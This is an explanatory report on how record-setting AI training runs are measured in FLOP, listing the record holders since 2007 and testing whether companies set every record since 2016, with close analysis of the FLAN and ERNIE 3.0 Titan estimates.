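# Who trains the largest AI models: industry's hold on record-setting training runs since 2016

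## What is a record-setting training run, and how is its size measured?

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of calculations, and that number has grown several-fold a year for more than a decade. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI development, estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020. Occasionally a developer announces a model that took more computation than any publicly known model before it. Companies appear to have set every such record since 2016. Anyone can check this claim run by run, as long as its terms are clearly defined and there is a way to measure the size of each run.

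The record matters mainly because computation is a rough guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI points to the link between training computation and scores on standard tests, and regulators have built on it. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify models that pose "systemic risks". The record also matters for research. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* that cutting-edge work in the field had become "synonymous with access to large compute budgets or computing clusters". If only companies can train the largest models, everyone else who wants to study those models has to go through them, and governments end up regulating systems that no public body has matched in size.

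### What goes into a training run

The models in this report are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions containing adjustable numbers called parameters. A model's size is its number of parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has about 175 billion. Language models learn from text that software has split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. Usually, the model predicts the next token, and a training algorithm then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. A training run is the whole process of fitting one model to data.

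The size of a training run, called its training compute, is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, which measures a chip's speed. Counts can also differ by a factor of two, because chips often perform a multiplication and an addition as one combined instruction. Some authors count this as one operation, while Epoch AI counts it as two to match the way chip makers quote speeds.

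Developers train AI models in stages, which can grow separately. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, defines pre-training as the initial phase, which uses large general-purpose datasets. Post-training then refines that base model, for instance by fine-tuning it on worked examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, earlier GPT releases were each roughly a hundred times larger than the last, but GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor. A company's newest flagship model therefore does not necessarily set a record for training size.

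Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to the fields of its model database, defines training compute as pre-training plus fine-tuning. A separate column gives the fine-tuning compute, but Epoch AI has a figure there for only 260 of 3,731 models. The totals leave out trial runs. Developers often train a system several times to choose good settings, but papers seldom report this, so Sevilla and colleagues recorded only the final run. A record therefore covers one successful run, and the whole project may have used much more compute.

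### Counting the operations

When a developer publishes the size of the model and of its training data, the arithmetic is short:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. In the forward pass, the network multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. In the backward pass, the training algorithm works out how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much work, or four operations. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that at each layer the algorithm computes one set of corrections for the parameters and another to pass back to the layer before, and each takes about as much work as the forward pass. If the run goes through the same data more than once, every repeat adds to the total.

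For GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, lists 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens:

6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP

(Rounding the size to 175 billion gives 3.15 × 10^23.) The calculation leaves out attention, the step in which the network relates each token to the others, because it typically accounts for less than 10% of the total. A single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip with a top speed of about 312 trillion FLOP per second, would need about 32 years at full speed to do this much arithmetic.

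In a mixture-of-experts model, only a fraction of the parameters are used for each token, and only those active parameters belong in the formula. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies this to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. The result is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give about 4 × 10^25, thirty times too much and enough to put the model over the EU threshold. Convolutional networks, common in image recognition, reuse the same few parameters across an image, so counting parameters gives too low a figure. Epoch AI counts the connections between units instead.

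### Working from the hardware

Developers who keep the size of their model or data to themselves sometimes let slip what machines they used. That allows a different estimate:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet and depends on the number format, since chips process 16-bit numbers much faster than 32-bit ones. Utilisation is the share of that peak that chips reach in practice. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50% as typical for large runs spread over many chips.

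GPT-4, from March 2023, is the standard example. The inputs did not come from OpenAI. The figures in circulation go back to a report by the semiconductor newsletter SemiAnalysis, Patel and Wong's *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023), which drew on "many sources": about 25,000 A100 chips, running for 90 to 100 days at 32 to 36% of peak. With the middle of each range:

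25,000 × 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.34 × (95 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The low ends of both ranges give 1.9 × 10^25 and the high ends give 2.4 × 10^25, so the result varies little if the reports are right. Epoch AI labels its GPT-4 estimate "speculative" because the inputs are secondhand. On these numbers, GPT-4 took about seventy times the compute of GPT-3. A run of that size would not be remarkable now. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 of them every month.

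Where both kinds of information exist, the two methods can be checked against each other. Meta disclosed that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 took 1,720,320 chip-hours on A100s, which comes to 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The model was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so operation counting gives 8.4 × 10^23, about 9% more. The estimates are close, but the 40% is itself a judgement, and 45% would have made the hardware figure the higher one. Epoch AI prefers operation counting because it needs no guess about utilisation.

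### When neither method works

One of the two remaining fallbacks is to use the run's cost, if it is public. An estimator can work out how much chip time the money would have bought, then proceed as in the hardware method. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's data as charts, lists this method as "Cost" among the possible sources of a figure.

The other fallback is to estimate compute from benchmark scores. Epoch AI collects models whose compute and scores are both known, and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. It then uses the curves to estimate the compute of a model that has published scores but undisclosed compute. It checks the procedure on held-out scores and also takes into account whatever is known about the developer's hardware. A developer with better data or methods gets a higher score from the same compute, so the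 curves would overestimate how much it used. To limit this error, Epoch AI fits the curves only to models of similar efficiency; for the leading language models of 2024, it used those at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It also gives every entry a confidence grade, the loosest of which allows an error of about thirtyfold in either direction.

### What the database covers

Epoch AI's database began as the 123 "milestone" systems that Sevilla and colleagues assembled for their 2022 study. By November 2026 it held 3,731 models, of which 1,429 had a figure for training compute and 1,128 counted as notable.

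To enter at all, a model must have reliable documentation, must learn from data, and must have gone through actual training. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* then gives the grounds on which staff mark a model as notable:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the dearest model to date if that is higher;
- more than a million monthly users;
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark;
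- historical significance, or comparable importance in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff.

Epoch AI previously used a lower citation threshold of 1,000, according to its older *Epoch Database Guide*. The notability criteria are unlikely to exclude a recent record, because the largest runs now cost far more than $1 million, which is enough to qualify.

"Frontier" refers only to a model's scale. The field guide defines a frontier model as one that was among the top five by training compute when it was released, while Epoch AI's main data page uses the top ten. Every record-holder is a frontier model under either definition, but most frontier models never held the record.

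A weekly automated web search finds models for the database, and staff add others by hand from news coverage, benchmark rankings, papers and suggestions. For the largest models, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) describes a wider search that includes software repositories and news in fifteen languages besides English. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018. Epoch AI calls its coverage of 2010 to 2018 "fair, but less thorough", so roughly the first two years of the period since 2016 are less well covered. The database could be missing a university project from 2016, but it is less likely to be missing one that was the largest in the world.

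The more serious gap is secrecy, because the database holds only public information. Even a famous model can lack a compute figure, as Anthropic's Claude 3 did in 2024. Sevilla and colleagues had already listed undisclosed corporate models as one possible reason that growth in the size of the largest runs had seemed to slow. Such models would add to industry's lead, but a secret government run would reduce it, and the data cannot rule one out.

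### Who gets the credit

Each model also has a sector label, which for joint projects depends on the classification rule. "Industry" means that the authors work for private sector organisations, and "academia" covers universities and other academic institutions. Nonprofits and research collectives have their own labels, but the published list has no separate label for governments or state-owned companies, so users of the data have had to devise their own rules. According to a note on the AI Index chart that the investment firm BOND reproduces, the chart includes government agencies under academia and reserves "industry" for models that companies made without any outside partner.

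The older rule classified a model by where its authors worked. Our World in Data's *Researcher Affiliation And Domain Type In Notable AI Systems Data (Epoch, 2023)* (2023) gives the most detailed version, in which a model was "industry" only if all its authors worked for companies and "academia" only if all were academics. A model with 30 to 70% of its authors in academia was a collaboration, and one with 71 to 99% from either sector was a collaboration with a majority from that sector. Epoch AI's own, looser guide set the threshold for a collaboration at 30% of authors from each sector and had extra labels for collaborations that leaned toward one sector.

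Under the newer rule, Epoch AI lists the organisations behind a model, and the label follows automatically from that list. The switch is hard to date. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026) still had the old description in April 2026. By November, Our World in Data had added the new description but still kept the old sentence about 30% of authors. It was also combining the types wherever Epoch AI listed several, as in "Academia and industry collaboration". Combinations with fewer than 20 notable models go into "Other".

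A paper with eighteen authors at a company and two at a university is 90% industry by author count, so it falls on the industry side rather than counting as a full collaboration. Under the newer rule, it counts as a collaboration if Epoch AI lists both institutions, just as an evenly split paper would. The newer rule is therefore a stricter test of the claim about industry, because a couple of academic co-authors can be enough to move a run out of the plain "industry" category. Neither rule depends on who owned the chips or paid for them, so a university team that trained its model on a company's machines would still count as academic.

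### The test

Sevilla and colleagues call a model record-setting if it used more compute than all previously released models. Here, a run counts as a record if its estimated training compute exceeds that of every publicly known run published earlier. Models without a compute estimate are left out, so they cannot set a record or prevent another model from setting one.

A run's date is when it was published, announced or released, whichever the database gives, not when training finished, so a lab that finishes first but publishes second can lose the record. Epoch AI enters the 15th when it knows only the month, and 1 July when it knows only the year, so the order of two runs from the same few weeks may be arbitrary.

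Records are also more sensitive than averages to single estimates. Sevilla and colleagues warn against fitting growth rates to records because a few outliers dominate the fit. Including two versions of the Go-playing system AlphaGo lengthened the doubling time for records after 2015 to about a year. An early estimate that is too high can distort the list of who set records, because a later run that was a real record may fall below it and not be counted.

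The claim is false in its strict form if any record published in 2016 or later belongs to academia, a nonprofit, a government, or a collaboration between a company and one of these. If the only exceptions are such collaborations, a weaker claim would still be true, that no one has set a record in that period without a company.

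## Which runs set the record, and who made them?

Companies made all sixteen record-setting runs since the start of 2016. The list below comes from Epoch AI's table of notable models from 1950 to September 2025, which it published with its figures on the size of training clusters. When several record-breaking models appeared on the same day, only the largest counts. The list starts in 2007, when Google took the record from a university.

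| Date | Model | Organisation | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of previous record | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 Jun 2007 | SB-LM | Google | 1.4 × 10^18 | 220 | Language |
| 16 Jan 2013 | DistBelief NNLM | Google | 2.6 × 10^18 | 1.9 | Language |
| 18 Jun 2014 | SPPNet | Microsoft, Xi'an Jiaotong University, University of Science and Technology of China | 3.4 × 10^18 | 1.3 | Images |
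| 4 Sep 2014 | VGG16 | University of Oxford | 1.2 × 10^19 | 3.5 | Images |
| 10 Sep 2014 | Seq2Seq | Google | 5.6 × 10^19 | 4.7 | Translation |
| 3 Dec 2014 | SNM-skip | Google | 3.0 × 10^20 | 5.4 | Language |
| 1 Oct 2015 | AlphaGo Fan | DeepMind | 3.8 × 10^20 | 1.3 | Go |
| 27 Jan 2016 | AlphaGo Lee | DeepMind | 1.9 × 10^21 | 5.0 | Go |
| 26 Sep 2016 | GNMT | Google | 6.6 × 10^21 | 3.5 | Translation |
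| 2 May 2018 | ResNeXt-101 32x48d | Facebook | 8.7 × 10^21 | 1.3 | Images |
| 17 Sep 2019 | Megatron-BERT | Nvidia | 2.2 × 10^22 | 2.5 | Language |
| 23 Oct 2019 | T5-11B | Google | 3.3 × 10^22 | 1.5 | Language |
| 30 Oct 2019 | AlphaStar | DeepMind | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3.3 | StarCraft II |
| 28 May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 3.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 | Language |
| 11 Aug 2021 | Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1.2 | Language |
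| 3 Sep 2021 | FLAN 137B † | Google | 2.0 × 10^24 | 5.4 | Language |
| 4 Apr 2022 | PaLM | Google | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.3 | Language |
| 29 Jun 2022 | Minerva † | Google | 2.7 × 10^24 | 1.08 | Mathematics |
| 15 Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7.8 | Language, images |
| 6 Nov 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo ‡ | OpenAI | 2.2 × 10^25 | 1.05 | Language, images |
| 6 Dec 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.3 | Language, images |
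| 17 Feb 2025 | Grok 3 | xAI | 3.5 × 10^26 | 7.0 | Language |
| 9 Jul 2025 | Grok 4 ‡ | xAI | 5.0 × 10^26 | 1.4 | Language |

† Further training of an existing model. ‡ Possibly further training of an existing model.

The list leaves out Meena, a Google chatbot from January 2020, because it only tied AlphaStar's record of 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. This is the only tie, and it arises because the published figures have just two significant digits. Google owned both developers, so including Meena would not change which company held the record.

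Even the estimates that Epoch AI grades as "confident" may be off by a factor of three, and ten of the sixteen steps from one record to the next since 2016 are smaller than that. Some neighbouring entries could therefore be in the wrong order.

### Before 2016

Universities used to set most of the records. They set seven of the eleven in Epoch AI's table between 1950 and 2000, counting two early perceptrons from a laboratory that Cornell University owned. Bell Labs, AT&T and IBM set the other four. The University of Montreal set the last of the eleven in November 2000 with a language model that took 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP to train, and that record stood for six and a half years.

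Google then beat that record by a factor of about 220 with SB-LM, a model it used to improve machine translation. SB-LM estimated the next word by counting how often sequences of words occurred in up to two trillion tokens of text, without using a neural network. The counting was simple, but there was so much text that Google spread the job over 1,500 machines. No university set a record again until 2014, when two Chinese universities shared one with Microsoft for SPPNet, an image-recognition network.

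AlexNet, the University of Toronto's image classifier of September 2012, is not on the list, although many accounts date the deep-learning boom from it. It won that year's ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories, by a wide margin. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, a third of what SB-LM had used five years earlier. That ranked it fourth at the time, behind three Google models: SB-LM, a second language model from 2007, and a network from two months earlier that had learned to recognise objects from unlabelled images. AlexNet would move up to second if the two language models were excluded because they only counted words.

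Sevilla and colleagues also date the deep-learning era from about 2010 rather than from AlexNet in 2012. They note that before AlexNet, other groups had trained networks of similar size or depth, used graphics chips to do it, and made large improvements on other tests. Their growth rates hardly change if the era starts in 2012.

### The last academic record

VGG16, an image classifier from Oxford, is the last record-holder that came from a university alone. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) tested whether networks with more layers recognise pictures better. Accuracy improved as they increased the depth to 16 to 19 layers, and their team came first in one part of the 2014 ImageNet competition and second in another.

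They needed only one computer for this. It had four Nvidia Titan Black graphics cards and took two to three weeks to train each network. The top speed of such a card is about 5.1 trillion FLOP per second, so assuming 40% utilisation and two and a half weeks:

4 × 5.1 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.4 × (17.5 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP

That matches Epoch AI's figure. Simonyan and Zisserman had a European Research Council grant, and Nvidia donated the GPUs. By the final version of the paper, both also listed Google DeepMind as a current affiliation.

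Google took the record back six days later with *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*. Three Google researchers, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), trained a network to translate English into French. They used one machine with eight graphics chips for about ten days, which was not much more equipment than the Oxford team had used.

The six days depend on how one counts, however. The network had 384 million parameters and went through 652 million words of English and French seven and a half times. Treating each word as one token:

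6 × 384 million × 652 million × 7.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP

This is slightly less than VGG16 used. Google got its best translations by combining five such networks, and five times 1.1 × 10^19 is almost exactly the 5.6 × 10^19 in Epoch AI's table. If each network counts as a separate run, Oxford kept the record for three months, until Google released SNM-skip in December 2014. Even if the estimate for SNM-skip is wrong, Microsoft passed VGG16 in February 2015 with an image classifier that took 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP to train.

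On any of these counts, companies have set every record since early 2015 at the latest, which makes 2016 a cautious starting date.

### Dating the large-scale era

In a 2022 study, Sevilla and colleagues divided the history of training compute into three eras. Up to about 2010, compute doubled roughly every 21 months, about as fast as chips improved. It then doubled about every six months as deep learning spread. Starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, a few models used far more compute than the rest. The researchers called this the Large-Scale Era and attributed it to large corporations, whose budgets "presumably enabled them to break the previous trend".

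The researchers were not sure that the large models were a separate group. They picked them out by eye, then chose a statistical cut-off that reproduced that selection. The paper's abstract puts the gap between these and ordinary models at 10 to 100 times, but its conclusion puts it at 100 to 1,000 times. The large models seemed to grow more slowly than ordinary ones, doubling about every ten months, but the main analysis included only 16 of them, and the researchers thought the difference might be noise.

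The same data would also fit a single trend that slowed slightly after 2017. Sevilla and colleagues preferred two trends, partly because this explained why earlier studies had disagreed so much. Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI had found a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. If there were two trends, that figure was too short because they had combined ordinary models from the early years with AlphaGo and its successors from the later ones.

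In Epoch AI's current figures, the break looks earlier and more gradual. AlphaGo Fan, from October 2015, used only 1.3 times as much compute as SNM-skip had ten months before. Between VGG16 in September 2014 and AlphaGo Lee in January 2016, the record rose about 160-fold in four steps. Google set two of these records, and DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, set the other two.

At first, a few flagship projects used far more training compute than everyone else, including most companies. Microsoft's ResNet-152, a highly influential image classifier released in December 2015, took 1.0 × 10^19 FLOP to train, which is less than VGG16 and about 1/190 of AlphaGo Lee.

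### Games, translation and photographs

AlphaGo Lee was the version of DeepMind's Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Epoch AI dates it to January, when DeepMind published its paper on the previous version, but it falls in 2016 either way. The program learned partly by playing against itself. Self-play can use almost any amount of compute, because each additional game provides new training data and requires the program to evaluate many positions.

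GNMT was the neural network that Google built to replace the older system behind Google Translate. Google had good reason to train on a large scale because it had enormous numbers of translated sentences and a product that millions of people used. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), Google's researchers reported training a basic English–French model for about six days on 96 Nvidia K80s, then refining it for about three more. That cannot be the run in Epoch AI's table, because even at full speed, 96 K80s would perform only about 4 × 10^20 operations in six days, a fifteenth of the listed figure.

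The estimate makes more sense for the models Google trained for actual use, which had training datasets 100 to 1,000 times larger than the public ones and were trained for more steps. The paper does not give the hardware for those runs, so the record depends on an extrapolation. If that estimate is too high, the next candidate is NASv3, a Google project from November 2016 that used a neural network to design other networks. It ran on 800 graphics chips and used 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP, slightly more than AlphaGo Lee.

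GNMT's record stood for 19 months, longer than any other since 2016. Facebook broke it in May 2018 with ResNeXt-101 32x48d, an image classifier. People normally have to label training photographs by hand, which limits how many a developer can use. Facebook instead used public Instagram photographs, with their hashtags as labels. The project's paper, *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018), describes training on up to 3.5 billion images with 336 graphics chips. A smaller version of the network took about 22 days to train. According to *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019), ResNeXt-101 32x48d had about 829 million parameters and was the largest version Facebook released.

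Three more records followed within six weeks in the autumn of 2019. With Megatron-BERT, a language model, Nvidia also showed how to split one network across 512 of its own chips. Google's T5 project compared many ways of training a language model, then scaled up the best to 11 billion parameters. Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate of $10 million in computing costs for the whole project, which includes far more than the final run.

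A week after T5, DeepMind published AlphaStar, which reached the highest rank in the strategy game StarCraft II. A StarCraft strategy that beats one opponent may lose badly to another, so DeepMind trained a league of twelve programs against each other for 44 days. Like the five translation networks, these programs only loosely count as a single run.

No game-playing program has held the record since. OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, would have held it if Epoch AI had dated it by its spring 2019 matches instead of its December 2019 paper.

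### Language models take over

GPT-3 took the record from AlphaStar in May 2020. OpenAI wanted to see whether a large enough language model could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, without retraining. General text suits very large runs because it is plentiful and needs no labeling. A model trained on it can also do many different tasks.

Such a model was also easier to make money from. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that publicity may have justified the expense of DeepMind's game projects, whereas OpenAI could sell access to GPT-3. They quote rough outside estimates of $12 million to train AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3, so GPT-3 may well have cost less even though it was the larger run.

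In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) found 81 models above 10^23 FLOP as of April 2024. Of these, 69 were language models, five combined language with vision, and seven were trained without any text. Rahman and colleagues say that more models now also accept images because such models are more useful than pure language models.

In August 2021, AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, trained Jurassic-1-Jumbo, a language model very similar in size to GPT-3, with a fifth more compute. Google overtook it within a month with FLAN 137B, although the estimate of FLAN's training compute is open to serious doubt. Google's PaLM followed in April 2022 with 540 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. Google used PaLM partly to demonstrate a new system for training one model across thousands of chips, in this case 6,144 of Google's own.

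GPT-4 used nearly eight times as much training compute as the previous record holder, the largest jump since 2016. OpenAI released it less than four months after ChatGPT, and it became ChatGPT's most capable paid version. Google responded with Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which used more than twice as much compute as GPT-4 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, 57,000 of Google's chips.

The record then stood for 14 months. During 2024, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI each released a model trained with at least 60% of Gemini Ultra's compute.

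The next large jump came from xAI, which Elon Musk had founded in 2023. To catch up with older rivals, the company built a computing cluster in Memphis that was one of the world's largest. xAI trained Grok 3 on 80,000 chips, with seven times as much compute as Gemini Ultra. It was the first model that Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put above 10^26 FLOP.

Epoch AI reports that GPT-3 was trained on 10,000 chips and Grok 4 on 200,000, a twentyfold increase. Training compute rose about 1,600-fold between the two. The remaining factor of 80 came from faster chips, longer training and better use of the hardware.

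The record for training compute rose about 3.2-fold a year from AlphaGo Lee to GPT-3, then about 4.2-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, which took about 260,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo Lee. These rates depend heavily on the runs chosen as endpoints, but at either rate, a record-holder falls far behind the frontier within a few years.

### Records from further training

Four of the sixteen entries may owe their place to extra training on an existing model. Epoch AI does not count such runs separately when it forecasts the number of large models. It treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, for example, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. The table behind the list of records gives them separate rows, each with all the compute that went into that model.

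Minerva is the clearest case of a record that depends on whether further training of an existing model counts as a new run. Google trained PaLM further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, which added about 8% to PaLM's training compute. If Minerva does not count, its place on the list goes to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which came out in November 2022 and used 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than PaLM.

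FLAN 137B is different because Google had not published the underlying model separately. Google fine-tuned a language model with 137 billion parameters on dozens of tasks written as instructions. Nearly all of the compute went into training the original model, a large run that Google first made public through FLAN.

OpenAI has not said whether GPT-4 Turbo came from a new run or from more work on GPT-4. Either way, its record means little, because the estimates for the two models differ by only 5%, and using the middle values of the leaked hardware figures for GPT-4 would close that gap.

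xAI indicated at Grok 4's launch that pre-training had used as much compute as Grok 3's. The additional compute went to reinforcement learning. This suggests that Grok 4 is Grok 3's base model with more post-training, but xAI has not published enough detail to confirm this.

Striking out Minerva, GPT-4 Turbo and Grok 4 and adding GPT-3.5 would leave fourteen records since 2016, all still made by companies.

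### A small group of firms

Google, counting DeepMind, made half of the sixteen record-setting runs. OpenAI made three, xAI two, and Facebook, Nvidia and AI21 Labs one each. Five of these six firms are American, though DeepMind did its work in London. The exception is AI21 Labs, which held the record for just 23 days.

Release dates have sometimes decided who set the record. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, ten days after Grok 3. It used 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, four times as much compute as Gemini Ultra, and would have set a record if it had come out two weeks earlier. Anthropic has never held the record on these estimates. Epoch AI's speculative figure for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, less than half of Grok 3's.

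Epoch AI names Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Larger runs have probably taken place since, but the leading companies now rarely publish enough to estimate their size.

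## Does any run since 2016 break the pattern?

A few runs come close enough to the record to test the claim that industry has trained every record-setting model since 2016. The strongest candidate is a Chinese language model that Baidu built with a state-backed laboratory. It misses the record only because of a doubtful figure for a Google model. Another is a game-playing program that OpenAI trained mostly while it was still purely a nonprofit. The rest would be exceptions only if the estimates were slightly off, if state-owned companies didn't count as industry, or if size were measured in parameters instead of operations.

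### ERNIE 3.0 Titan and the figure for FLAN

ERNIE 3.0 Titan is a language model with 260 billion parameters. Baidu, the Chinese search company, made it with Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in Shenzhen. According to the paper introducing it, *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (2021), they used computing clusters at both institutions. Epoch AI dates the model to 23 December 2021 and puts its training compute at 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

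Google's FLAN 137B held the record on the list at that point, with 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Without FLAN, the largest earlier run would have been Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model that Microsoft and Nvidia announced in October 2021. It took 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than Titan. Whether a state-backed laboratory shared the record therefore depends on the figure for FLAN.

That figure conflicts with another in the same table. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, write that the base model, which accounts for nearly all of FLAN's compute, was LaMDA-PT, the pre-trained model behind Google's LaMDA chatbot. Yet Epoch AI's February 2022 entry for LaMDA lists only 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

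The higher number is easy to reproduce. Wei and colleagues give the pre-training dataset as 2.49 trillion tokens, so one complete pass through it would take:

6 × 137 billion × 2.49 trillion ≈ 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP

But 2.49 trillion is the size of the dataset, and a developer can stop training long before reaching the end of it. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, give enough detail to show that Google did stop early. They pre-trained the model for 57.7 days on 1,024 of Google's TPU v3 chips, at 56.5% of the chips' top speed of 123 trillion FLOP per second:

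1,024 × 1.23 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.565 × (57.7 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3.55 × 10^23 FLOP

Google's researchers state the same total. It corresponds to about 430 billion tokens, roughly a sixth of the dataset. Even at full speed, the chips could have performed only 6.3 × 10^23 operations in that time. At the reported utilisation, they would have needed about 325 days to reach 2.0 × 10^24.

The two papers probably describe the same pre-training run, although Thoppilan and colleagues give a slightly larger dataset of 2.81 trillion tokens. Wei and colleagues put the energy used in pre-training at 451 megawatt-hours, exactly what the LaMDA team calculated for its 57.7 days. A run of 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP on the same chips would have used about 2,500 megawatt-hours.

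The number of training steps also suggests that pre-training used about 430 billion tokens rather than a full pass through the data. Wei and colleagues note that their 30,000 steps of fine-tuning came to less than 2% of the pre-training steps. LaMDA's pre-training used batches of 256,000 tokens, so 430 billion tokens would take about 1.7 million steps, and 30,000 is 1.8% of that. For a full pass, the share would be 0.3%, which would be odd to describe as "less than 2%".

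Fine-tuning cannot make up the difference. It took about 60 hours on 64 chips, which comes to at most 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP, or half a percent of the pre-training compute.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives LaMDA a higher total, 5.54 × 10^23 FLOP, based on 674 billion tokens. That is hard to reconcile with the hardware details, because the chips would have had to run at 88% of their top speed for all 57.7 days. Even this total is far below the figure for Megatron-Turing NLG. FLAN's listed compute is almost certainly several times too high, and correcting it changes who held the record from September 2021 to April 2022.

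| Date | Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Record if FLAN took 2.0 × 10^24? | Record if FLAN took 3.6 × 10^23? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Aug 2021 | Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | 3.7 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 Sep 2021 | FLAN 137B | Google | Disputed | Yes | No |
| 11 Oct 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft, Nvidia | 8.6 × 10^23 | No | Yes |
| 8 Dec 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | 6.3 × 10^23 | No | No |
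| 23 Dec 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, Peng Cheng Laboratory | 1.0 × 10^24 | No | Yes |
| 4 Apr 2022 | PaLM | Google | 2.5 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes |

If the figure of 5.54 × 10^23 is right, FLAN held the record for five weeks, until Megatron-Turing NLG. If the corrected, lower figure is right, FLAN never held the record, and AI21 Labs held it for two months instead of 23 days. With either figure, Titan took the record on 23 December and kept it for 102 days.

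### How firm is Titan's own figure?

The estimate for Titan has the same weakness as the one for FLAN. Titan reused the dataset of its predecessor, ERNIE 3.0, which *ERNIE 3.0* (2021) describes as four terabytes of text together with a large knowledge graph, a database of facts and the links between them. To convert the size of a Chinese developer's dataset into tokens, *Compute-intensive models*, a public listing of Epoch AI's estimates, uses 167 million tokens per gigabyte in its entry for ByteDance's Doubao-pro. Applied to four terabytes, the same rate gives 668 billion tokens, and so for one full pass:

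6 × 260 billion × 668 billion ≈ 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP

This matches the listed figure, which suggests that figure also assumes a full pass through the data. But Titan was still training when its developers published the paper, so they may not have completed one.

Titan needed about 550 billion tokens, or 82% of one pass through its training data, to exceed Megatron-Turing NLG's training compute. Its predecessor, the 10-billion-parameter ERNIE 3.0, was probably trained on fewer. Epoch AI lists ERNIE 3.0 at 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which implies about 370 billion tokens. With the same amount of data, Titan would have taken 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than either Megatron-Turing NLG or Gopher.

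Epoch AI lists 1,920 chips for Titan. Peng Cheng Laboratory's cluster used Huawei's Ascend 910, which has a top speed of about 256 trillion FLOP per second. If all 1,920 chips were Ascend 910s running at 30% utilisation, the full 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP would take about 80 days. A run of that length is feasible, but without a published training time, the hardware figures can't confirm that Titan's training used that much compute.

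So FLAN is not a good reason to keep Titan off the list, but Titan's developers had not published a finished model of the necessary size. For the winter of 2021–22, it is therefore unproven that companies made every record-setting run without outside partners. If Titan's listed figure is right, that claim is false, because a state-backed institute supplied part of the computing power and shares the credit. Either way, no one has set a record without a company, since Baidu was involved in Titan.

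### OpenAI Five and OpenAI's legal status

OpenAI Five, which played the five-a-side video game Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions, OG, on 13 April 2019. Epoch AI dates the system to 13 December 2019, when OpenAI published its paper on it. By then, DeepMind's AlphaStar had set a higher record.

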